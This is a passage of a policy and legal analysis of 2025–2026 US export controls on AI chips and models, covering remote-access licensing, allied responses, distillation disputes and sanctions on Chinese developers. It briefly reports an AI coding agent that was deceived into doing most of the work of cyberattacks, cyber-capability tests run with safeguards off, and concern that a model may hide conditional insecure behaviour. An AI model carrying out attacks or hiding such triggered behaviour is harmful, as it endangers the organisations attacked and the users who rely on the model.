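By then Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, had sued the government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, describes Legion as an American company with developers in Canada. Legion asked a court to cancel the directive, partly because it thought the department had exceeded its powers. The company had much less at stake once it could use the models again, so the case may not settle whether remote access counts as an export.

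#### How allies reacted

No company in Europe had received an order, so allied governments had little to resist and a blocking statute would not have helped them. Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

The European Union responded by stressing digital sovereignty, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". He thought it was in America's own interest for its technology to be used around the world, and that it was too early to tell how decisions like the June directive would affect that goal.

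Sharaf was in Washington for an event of Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a group of countries that share supply chains for chips and AI. The State Department announced that week that 35 countries had signed its declaration on AI. The department's under-secretary for economic affairs, Jacob Helberg, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive". The signatures show that governments still wanted to work with Washington after the June directive, though signing a declaration is easy and does not prevent a country from looking for other suppliers.

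After July the government again let American companies decide which foreigners to serve. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. This was legal, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to China's armed forces.

### Chips that Chinese companies bought or rented abroad

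The same subsidiaries would have needed a licence to buy advanced American chips. Since November 2023 the United States has required one for any buyer whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the buyer operates.

Some exporters seem to have thought that this requirement ended with the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved part of it to another section of the regulations. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau issued guidance to correct them. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains that the May 2025 decision suspended only the new requirements, not the older one. An exporter selling to a company in Singapore, Malaysia or the Emirates therefore has to find out who owns the company. The Bureau told genuine data centre operators that they could keep using chips they already had, and pointed exporters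 to its procedure for reporting their own violations.

Chinese companies that could not buy chips could still rent access to them. The Bureau held in a January 2009 opinion that export rules did not cover supplying computing power over the internet. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, American rules therefore did not stop foreign data centres from offering remote access to customers in countries that could not import the chips.

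In November 2026 the United States blacklisted South-East Asian firms, including the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed and companies linked to Alibaba. The New York Times had reported that one company, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

The Megaspeed case shows how long it can take to establish who is using a set of chips. Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that American officials inspected Megaspeed's goods and documents in June 2025. Singapore eventually gave a former Megaspeed executive a stern warning for knowingly giving the police inaccurate information and barred the executive from returning. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed 17 months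 after the inspection.

### Who needs a licence under the remote-access rule

A blacklisting affects only the companies it names, and their customers can move to another data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers data centres in general. It refers to AI as "super intelligence", as a recent executive order requires.

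The rule applies when a data centre supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a total TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. That is less than half what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer in the middle group import each year without a licence.

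| Who | Situation | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip seller, anywhere | Knows that a data centre will supply more than the threshold to a Chinese-owned company | A licence before delivery |
| Chip seller, anywhere | Delivers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence, or only a report if the buyer's ultimate parent is American |
| Data centre operator | Starts supplying more than the threshold to a Chinese-owned company | A licence |
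| Data centre operator | Already did so before 19 November | A licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 |
| Seller or operator | The Chinese-owned company uses the power for a commercial recommender system | No licence under the remote-access control |

Suppose a Malaysian company in Johor has 2,000 H100s and wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese model developer.

1. The 1,000 chips have a total TPP of 15.8 million, which is above the threshold, so the Malaysian company has to ask Washington for a licence.
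2. It could try renting out 500 chips in each of two data centres. If the two sites are networked and share their work, the Bureau adds them together, so it still needs a licence.
3. It could rent out only 700 chips, which would keep it below the threshold, at about 11 million.
4. If it wants to buy more advanced chips, the seller needs a licence to send them to Malaysia, even if no Chinese company will ever use them.

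The usual 25% threshold for American content does not exempt these chips either, because a chip that the rule covers remains covered when someone builds it into a foreign server.

The Bureau controls the chips and what their owner does with them. It has not declared that supplying computing power is itself an export, although the June letter did declare that giving access to a model is one. American export law already treats a change in an item's use or user within one country as a "transfer", and the new rule applies that idea to a data centre that takes on a Chinese customer. Washington can therefore claim authority over a chip that has been running in Johor for two years, and over an owner who had no part in the original sale.

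This gives the United States more power over installed chips, but it does not affect the German machine maker, which runs a Chinese model on its own servers for its own use, because the rule depends on who receives the computing power, not on whose model is running. A German cloud company would need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to the model's Chinese developer.

Wiley thinks the rule narrows the Bureau's old position but does not entirely overturn it. Morrison Foerster objects that, elsewhere in the text, the Bureau makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements with Chinese customers. Many operators could have relied on the 2009 opinion when they signed those contracts. The rule still applies to those contracts, as President Reagan's 1982 pipeline controls did to existing contracts.

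The exemption for recommender systems, which choose what to show users of online shops and social media, may be hard to enforce. The operator has to know what its tenant is computing, and the tenant can use the same chips to train a language model at other times.

Thailand and Brazil, two of the five countries that now need chip licences, are formally major non-NATO allies of the United States. The Bureau chose the five because it thinks chips sent there are unusually likely to be diverted to China. An American cloud company in Johor, Malaysia, can import chips if the exporter files a report, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there needs a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule had treated companies from Japan and the other favoured allies more like American ones.

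Under the rule, governments as well as companies could face penalties. The Bureau will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the possible penalties for them include import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system.

The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to show that an advanced chip is not meant for AI data centres, depending on where the chip's designer is based. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on closed model weights. Washington therefore no longer has a general rule for restricting American models, and may have to send another letter if it wants to restrict one again.

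### Singapore and Malaysia

The governments most affected decided to cooperate. On 17 November Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but would take "clear and firm" action against businesses that used Singapore to get around them. He also offered to help American officials carry out checks there. A government spokesperson had made the same point about circumvention the day before, as quoted in Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026). Two ministries added that they were talking to the affected companies and the American authorities, in a joint statement carried by Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026).

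Singapore has little reason to worry about part of the rule. Tham reports that the country accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 but that only 1% of Nvidia's chips were in use there, because sellers book sales in Singapore and send most of the chips straight to other countries. Wong thought Singapore could manage losing some of that trade and was more concerned about chips for companies and data centres in Singapore. The same day, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the American under-secretary in charge of export controls, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access".

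Malaysia has more to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply with the US rules. The government did not yet know exactly what the rules required, and The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that it asked Washington about licences and about services that data centres provide to third parties. The ministry planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once it had official requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

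Some of the cooperation began before the rule. On 12 November Johari said that Malaysia was considering a law to let the government monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)). Malaysia was already under scrutiny over whether companies were using the country to evade American controls, so the proposal may still have been a response to pressure from Washington.

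The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that on 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He said Malaysia would not, however, agree to any condition that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing there and making chips for their own markets. Neither condition is among the main parts of the November rule, which concerns chips entering Malaysia, so Anwar was probably describing the wider negotiations. He told parliament that Malaysia had no other choice if it wanted to advance its chip industry, and mentioned a $15 billion Google project.

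For a data centre operator, the cost of obeying the controls depends on whether it can find other customers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a report that Asian data centres were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting an Nvidia B300, a newer and more powerful chip than the H100, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November. An operator renting 1,000 of these chips to a Chinese tenant at the October price would earn about $68 million a year. It would lose less than $5 million of that if an American tenant took over at the November price, but all of it if the chips stood idle.

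Most operators will probably obey even if they expect to lose a lot of rent, because they need new chips to stay in business and Washington can stop the deliveries. TSMC was in a similar position when it gave up Huawei as a customer. If an operator has assets in China, a Chinese customer it drops could sue it there under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, as Hikvision's subsidiary sued the Singapore shipping company.

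### Delays at Moonshot and Z.AI

The first reports of the rule's effect on Chinese laboratories come from anonymous sources. They told reporters that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. Z.AI had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5 and release it by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

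Z.AI was already behind schedule before the rule took effect, so the rule did not cause all of the delay. One of the sources blamed the earlier delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, the training of a model on another model's answers. Four days after the rule took effect, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4. The company claims that a new design lets the model match others around three times its size.

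Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of access, but the rule may not cause one. The Bureau will consider licence applications case by case, parties to existing arrangements have 90 days to obtain a licence, and smaller amounts of computing power need no licence. The rule's effect will depend heavily on how many licences the Bureau grants.

### Security and reliable supply

The Bureau argues for the November rule on the grounds that a chip is as useful to a Chinese laboratory in Johor as in Shanghai. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as closing a gap in the restrictions on physical exports. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. The text lists the dangers as better weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, as well as cyber-espionage, sabotage,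 theft of algorithms and disinformation.

There is good evidence for the danger to computer security. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked its coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and that a few of the attacks succeeded. The group didn't need the model's weights, which supports the June directive's premise that access alone can be dangerous. But the group deceived the model about the nature of the work, and attackers willing to do that might well lie about their nationality too.

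American models were also still better at cyberattacks than the best Chinese open-weight ones. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have found them less helpful. Even so, in the summer of 2026, keeping American models from attackers would have denied them capabilities they could not get from a model they could download.

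However, the June directive also denied Fable to defenders. A bank in Madrid could not use it to find flaws in its own software during those 19 days. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to American models is a privilege that Washington can withdraw within days, even from allies, who should treat this as a security risk. They recommend that allies negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a hedge, because they think very few countries can build leading models of their own.

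Some former American officials expect allies to go further and change suppliers. Saif Khan, who advised the Commerce Secretary on emerging technologies, told a panel that much of the world would probably prefer Chinese open-weight models to leading American ones, "at least on the margin". He said this soon after the shutdown, as a prediction rather than a finding about what companies had done.

How far companies move away from American models should depend on how good the alternatives are. Suppose a Dutch power company uses an American hosted model to check its software, and the model is worth €3 million a year more to it than the best open-weight one. Another 19-day shutdown would cost the company €6 million in delays. If it cares only about average costs, it should switch only if it expects a shutdown at least once every two years.

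But the company could also keep an open-weight model installed as a spare. If the spare costs €300,000 a year and reduces the damage from a shutdown to €1 million, it pays for itself when the chance of a shutdown is above 6% a year. With the spare, the company should stay with the American model even if it expects a shutdown every year, because the spare and the shutdown together would cost only €1.3 million. So American companies may lose few customers to the June directive at first, but the directive may give many of those who stay a reason to install a Chinese model and learn how to use it.

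## Chinese chips and models in allied countries, 2025 and 2026

The US government restricted access to American chips and models while also trying to persuade companies abroad not to use Chinese ones. It started with Huawei's AI chips in May 2025 and turned to Chinese models in 2026. So far it has mostly issued warnings and threats, and no American rule penalises a foreign company merely for running a Chinese open-weight model.

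### Huawei's Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025, the day the Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned companies not to use Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. It relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, use or service an item under American export control if they know that somebody has broken the export rules in connection with it, even if they did not break the rules themselves.

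BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) lists three Ascend chips and presumes that making them broke American rules. For a data centre in Italy that bought some, the reasoning would go like this:

1. Huawei probably designed the chip with American software, or a factory made it on machines that depend on American technology. The foreign direct product rule therefore covers it.
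2. Huawei needed an American licence to send the design to the factory, and the factory needed one to send back the finished chips.
3. Unless they had those licences, making the chip broke American rules.
4. The guidance tells the data centre that a violation is highly probable, which counts as knowledge.
5. If the data centre uses the chip, it breaks American law too.

The data centre can avoid this by getting its supplier to confirm that the licences existed. BIS also promises not to punish anyone who obtains a chip only to analyse what it can do. Otherwise, penalties can include fines, imprisonment and the loss of access to American exports.

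This extends American jurisdiction very far, because the original breach took place between Chinese companies in China and the Italian data centre may never have dealt with an American. Ruys and Ryngaert's objection that goods have no nationality applies fully here.

BIS had done something similar once before. Lichtenbaum (2025) explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* that the bureau used to apply the prohibition mainly to companies that reported their own violations. In 2022 it published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia illegally, so that anyone who serviced one could no longer claim ignorance. Lichtenbaum, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, adds that BIS officials have read the Ascend guidance very broadly in talks with industry, saying it could cover a company that supplies a part for someone else's Ascend server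 or updates software supporting the chip. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis unclear, because such a supplier arguably does nothing to the chip itself.

BIS's press release originally said that using the chips "anywhere in the world" would break American export controls. Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* reports that the bureau soon removed those words. But the guidance itself still addresses companies "in the United States and abroad", so the new wording was more diplomatic but not much narrower.

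On 21 May China responded with its warning about the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, so in principle the United States could now punish the Italian data centre for using an Ascend chip, and China could punish it for refusing one. In practice the data centre could avoid both by buying Nvidia chips and saying it chose them because they were better.

Few companies outside China faced this choice in 2025. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would go to customers in China. It is therefore hard to know how many foreign sales the guidance prevented.

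### Malaysia's Huawei project

Six days after the guidance, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would be the first to run Ascend servers on a national scale. According to Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Downplays Huawei Deal as US Checks China’s AI Reach* (2025), Teo's prepared speech included a promise of 3,000 units by 2026, with DeepSeek supplying a model. A day later the government distanced itself from the announcement.

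There may never have been a deal to cancel. Lim (2025), in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*, reports that Teo's office retracted the remarks about Huawei. Huawei told Lim that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the Malaysian government had bought none. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had meanwhile shared reports of the speech to justify repealing the AI Diffusion Rule.

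Malaysia had good reason to avoid an argument with Washington, because its data centres depended on American chips and Washington was still deciding what would replace the rule. Two months later, Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips.

On 26 October 2025, Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which set the American tariff on most Malaysian goods at 19%. Malaysia agreed to align with unilateral American export controls and to stop its companies from undermining them by supplying what American companies no longer could. Under another article, if the United States restricted imports from a third country for security reasons, Malaysia would adopt a measure with equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for one. That article refers to shared security concerns, which gives Malaysia some room to object. China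 expressed grave concern about the agreement the following month.

Malaysia's promise to align with American export controls could turn them into Malaysian controls. A company in Johor could then no longer argue that Washington lacked jurisdiction, because its own government would be enforcing the rule. It is less certain that the promise would cover the use of a Huawei chip already in Malaysia, since the text refers to export controls.

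In February 2026, before the agreement had come into force, a US Supreme Court ruling removed the tariff that Malaysia had made concessions to reduce. This took away much of the reason to ratify the agreement. Anwar's remarks to parliament in December 2026 suggest that the two governments were still negotiating over chips. The alignment clause is therefore better evidence of what Washington wants from its partners than of Malaysia's current obligations.

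### The dispute over distillation

Suppose a developer wants to use distillation to make a small model that can solve geometry problems. It gives 100,000 problems to a stronger model, keeps the answers, and trains the small model to produce similar ones. The small model gains some of the stronger model's ability, although the developer has never seen the stronger model's weights.

Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling somebody else's model without permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all described large-scale attempts to extract their models' abilities, including campaigns involving the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours penalties, infers from the size of the campaigns that the laboratories find distillation valuable, but acknowledges that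 the public record does not show how much any one laboratory relies on it.

Proof is difficult because a question asked to collect training data looks much like any other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution compared finding the unauthorised requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models*.

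It is also unclear whether distillation is legally theft. The American companies sell their models' answers, so a customer who trains a model on those answers may be breaking a contract without stealing a trade secret. Companies that deceive a provider to get access are in a weaker legal position, and the American accusations focus on these companies.

### Warnings, delays and threats

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, signed a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. The memorandum committed the administration to sharing information with American laboratories and to "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but imposed no penalties. The next day, according to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Allied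 governments received a warning about these companies, much as they had about Huawei in 2019, before Washington had taken any comparable action itself.

In June 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that in 2025 an American government committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The Trump administration had held off listing them to avoid friction with Beijing. An ally deciding whether to drop DeepSeek could reasonably have asked why the United States had not acted on its own committee's decision.

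The threats sharpened in July, after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that SiliconANGLE said matched the most advanced American ones. (It lagged well behind them in the cyberattack tests.) On 21 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the government would examine Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and could sanction their makers. *US threatens to sanction Chinese AI; Huang pushes back* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent's evidence was that officials had found "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Axios had reported on 20 July that the administration was considering a full ban on Chinese open-source models, but officials distanced themselves from that report.

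In a more specific post on 22 July, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and Entity List designations for distillation attacks that "cross the line into IP theft", according to Trivium China's *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026). This implies that some distillation does not cross the line. China's Commerce Ministry said the threats had no factual or legal basis and called them a form of AI hegemony, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

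The sanctions of October 2026 concerned Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom an American jury had convicted of stealing the company's confidential technology. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that Washington sanctioned Ding's company and entities connected to MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm that had given Ding's company seed money. Investors in a company that uses stolen technology can therefore face sanctions too. But this case involved ordinary theft of trade secrets rather than distillation. As of mid-October, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026), Washington had put no open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

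### Who uses Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Their foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares the trend with the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. The chairs think models will be harder to deal with, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

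The investigation found that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

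Neither company had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one. The chairs did not accuse either company, or Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, of breaking a law, at least in the parts reviewed by Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

Worldwide figures also suggest heavy use of Chinese models. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), says that Qwen had the largest family of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights. Developers had made over 100,000 models from it, and seven of the site's ten most downloaded models in November and December 2025 came from Chinese laboratories, according to a summary on longform.social. These numbers measure interest better than use, because an engineer may download a model repeatedly without deploying it, and a company may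 use a single download for millions of conversations.

Downloads also say little about where a model ends up, so evidence for allied and partner countries comes mostly from particular cases:

- **Japan.** Nikkei reported in 2025 that six of the ten leading models from Japanese developers were based on DeepSeek or Qwen.
- **Singapore.** In November 2025 the state-backed programme AI Singapore released a version of its South-East Asian language model built on Qwen. Earlier versions had used models from Google and Meta.
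- **South Korea.** In January 2026 the government eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, from a competition to build a national model. Naver's entry had used a component from Qwen.

These cases show that developers in partner countries use Chinese weights even for projects meant to reduce dependence on foreigners, though they don't establish market share. Some customers abroad also use Chinese models without choosing to. Anysphere, an American company, has acknowledged that it based a product on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so a programmer in Munich who uses that product may be using a Chinese model.

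### Two bills in Congress

Two bills would turn the threats over distillation into law. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in April. The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act, has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. Both bills would require officials to identify those responsible for "model extraction attacks" within 180 days and to publish a list of them.

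| | House bill | BLADE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Department in charge of the assessment | State | Commerce |
| Entity List | A committee votes on whether to add an attacker | Commerce must add every attacker it identifies |
| Blocking sanctions | The president may impose them | The president must impose them |
| How the president can hold back | By doing nothing | By certifying to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest |
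| Progress | Approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April 2026 | Introduced and referred to a committee |

Just Security prefers the House version, arguing that a president can bargain better if sanctions remain optional. A Chinese laboratory has more reason to stop if doing so could spare it sanctions. The delayed Entity List additions support the opposite argument, since a president who is free not to act may well choose not to, and the threat then loses its force. The difference between optional and mandatory sanctions is smaller than it looks, however, because a law that requires sanctions can also let the president waive them. President Clinton used a waiver in 1998 to spare Total the penalties that the Iran and Libya law required.

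Both bills could also apply to companies in allied countries, because they define an attacker as any foreign person, wherever based, who extracts a closed American model's abilities without authorisation. Breaking terms of service that forbid training another model on the outputs counts as unauthorised extraction. Suppose a French start-up pays for an American model, has it write 50,000 answers about French tax law, and trains its own model on them in breach of the terms. If the Commerce Department identified the start-up, the BLADE Act would require the president to freeze its American property unless he granted a waiver.

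Neither bill penalises a company merely for using a model that somebody else distilled, so downloading one would not make the German machine maker a target.

Neither bill is law. The House Rules Committee (2026) received the text of the House bill as a proposed amendment in June, and Just Security had expected supporters to try to attach it to the annual defence bill. Each bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the next Congress convenes in January 2027.

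### What the Entity List would do to a user

A listing restricts supplies to a company but does not forbid anyone to use its products. If Moonshot were listed, a supplier would need a licence to send it an American chip, but the machine maker could still use Moonshot's products because it would not be sending the company anything.

Washington added Zhipu, a leading open-weight developer also known as Z.AI, to the list in January 2025. The company has continued to publish its weights. The House chairs note that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology called Zhipu's newest model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks released up to September 2026.

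A listing can still affect users indirectly. If the developer loses access to chips, its hosted service may slow down and its next model may be delayed. The November rule on remote access could have these effects on Moonshot. Some companies will also drop a listed developer's model because a lawyer tells them the developer is on a government blacklist.

### What blocking sanctions would do

The Treasury has not imposed blocking sanctions on any leading developer of open-weight models, so the effect of such sanctions on users has to be inferred from the general rules. Sanctions on Moonshot would bind the German machine maker's American employees, and probably its American subsidiary, but not the company itself.

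A foreigner can nevertheless break American law by causing an American to violate sanctions. If the machine maker paid Moonshot in dollars for a hosted model, the payment would probably pass through an American bank, which could be a violation. The company could also pay in euros. The maximum civil fine for each violation is about $380,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. For 12 monthly dollar payments worth €40,000 each, the fines could reach about $4.6 million, roughly what the model saves the company in a year. If the chance of a fine were 10%, the company's expected loss would be less than half a million dollars, and it would do better to keep paying.

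It would be far more serious for the company to be sanctioned itself. American sanctions orders often let the Treasury freeze the property of anyone who gives a sanctioned company material support. Regular fees to Moonshot could count as material support in any currency, but downloading free weights is much harder to describe that way. The company would be at greater risk if it also sent Moonshot improvements to the model or paid for customisation.

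The law behind the October 2026 sanctions poses a different danger, because it also covers foreigners who knowingly benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets. If Washington publicly declared that a model contained stolen secrets, it could try to argue that a large user was benefiting knowingly. That would extend the law well beyond its use against Ding's company and its investors. The government would also have to show that distillation had taken trade secrets, which is disputed.

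#### Exemptions for published material

American export law exempts software and information that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Weights on a public site normally qualify, so the machine maker can send a copy to its Polish factory without the US government's permission. The reasoning behind the Ascend guidance does not extend to these weights either, because General Prohibition 10 covers only items under American export control. Even a model trained on illegally made chips would normally fall outside the prohibition once its developer had published the weights.

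Some newer weights may not clearly qualify for the exemption. The House chairs say new Chinese licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. People could still share copies under a licence that only charges for commercial use, but perhaps not under one that forbids redistribution.

The emergency powers act, the sanctions law on which both bills rely, does not let the president restrict imports or exports of "information or informational materials". Congress wrote this exemption with publications, films and recordings in mind. In 2020, two federal courts found that it probably protected TikTok from a ban under the act, because people use the app to exchange such materials.

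One can reasonably argue that published weights qualify too, because they are a finished file that anyone can copy and the act applies whatever the format. But people use weights to run a machine rather than to read them, and the Treasury interprets the exemption narrowly when software or services are involved. The courts do not appear to have settled the question. The exemption would do little for a company using a hosted model, because the Treasury normally limits it to materials that already exist, and a hosted model generates each answer on request.

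What happened to Tornado Cash, a program that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments, suggests what might happen to download sites. After the Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, the American site GitHub removed its code. The next month the Treasury said that Americans could still copy and publish the code, and GitHub restored it. In 2024 an appeals court held that the Treasury could not block the parts of the program that nobody could change or control, because they were not property. A downloaded model is also beyond its maker's control, but Moonshot keeps the copyright in its models and sets licence conditions, so it has a better claim to own them than anyone had to those parts of Tornado Cash.

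Hugging Face could therefore react to sanctions by removing Moonshot's models before consulting the Treasury. The machine maker would then have to get the next version from a Chinese site.

### Three ways of using the same model

The machine maker's position depends on how it runs the model. Except for the first row, which Zhipu's case partly confirms, these results are inferences from the rules:

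| American measure | Hosted by its maker | Open weights, rented cloud | Open weights, own servers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maker on the Entity List | Use stays lawful, but the service may get worse | Use stays lawful | Use stays lawful |
| Blocking sanctions on the maker | Dollar fees may cause a violation, and any fees may count as support | An American cloud company may remove the model | The existing copy keeps working, but updates may be harder to get |
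| Ascend guidance | Applies mainly to the maker, if it uses those chips | Applies mainly to the cloud company, if it uses them | Applies to the machine maker, if it uses them |
| Ban on American government purchases | May lose government sales | May lose government sales | May lose government sales |

Sanctions aimed only at the model's developer would still make the user less willing to keep using it over time. If the machine maker could get no new versions, its old copy would gradually fall behind the alternatives. Suppose the annual saving fell from €4 million to €1 million after two years. If the United States then threatened the company's €900 million of American sales, the company should give up the model whenever the chance of punishment exceeded 0.11%, compared with 0.44% today.

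Rules about products sold in the United States would be more effective and easier to defend in law. The order against DeepSeek is one such rule, although it covers only federal civilian agencies. Zhou describes a provision in the Senate's defence bill that would make the Pentagon ban models associated with ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot, as well as models substantially derived from theirs. A separate bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would apply a similar ban to the whole federal government, and that ban would include software built on the banned models.

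The United States has already gone further for cars. A January 2025 rule bans the sale of new cars with certain Chinese-linked software for connectivity or automated driving, starting with the 2027 model year. German carmakers must follow it to sell new cars in America. A comparable rule for industrial machines could forbid the machine maker to sell American customers a machine whose control software came from a Chinese model, but it would still allow the company to write its manuals with that model in Stuttgart.

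### The case for restriction

The intellectual property case starts from the cost of developing a leading model. If a rival can copy much of that model through distillation, which involves collecting the model's answers, it can charge less, and American laboratories will earn less from their research. Just Security argues that the laboratories cannot stop this alone, because Chinese developers gain a lot from distillation and risk very little.

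Penalising users abroad would be an odd remedy. Secondary sanctions on Iranian oil work by stopping money from reaching Iran, but a company that runs free weights on its own servers sends the developer no money, as Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees. The developer would lose popularity, which has some value. *Two Loops* argues that wide use of Chinese models leads to further improvements and then to still wider use. That argument concerns competition with China, however, and would apply equally to a Chinese model that had copied nothing.

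Better defences at the laboratories would burden allied users much less. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October 2026 that new measures had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of its models' reasoning that outsiders could extract. The company also acknowledged that the measures had cost it revenue and could disrupt legitimate customers. If other American laboratories did the same, the case for sanctioning foreigners would be weaker.

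The House chairs also make a security argument that does not depend on theft. They warn that a Chinese model may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, and that a company may not know which of its products contain one. The committees accept that running a model on local servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China, but this does not show whether the model writes insecure code under particular conditions. Insecure code is a greater concern for a power company than for a company drafting manuals, which supports the chairs' proposal to bar Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

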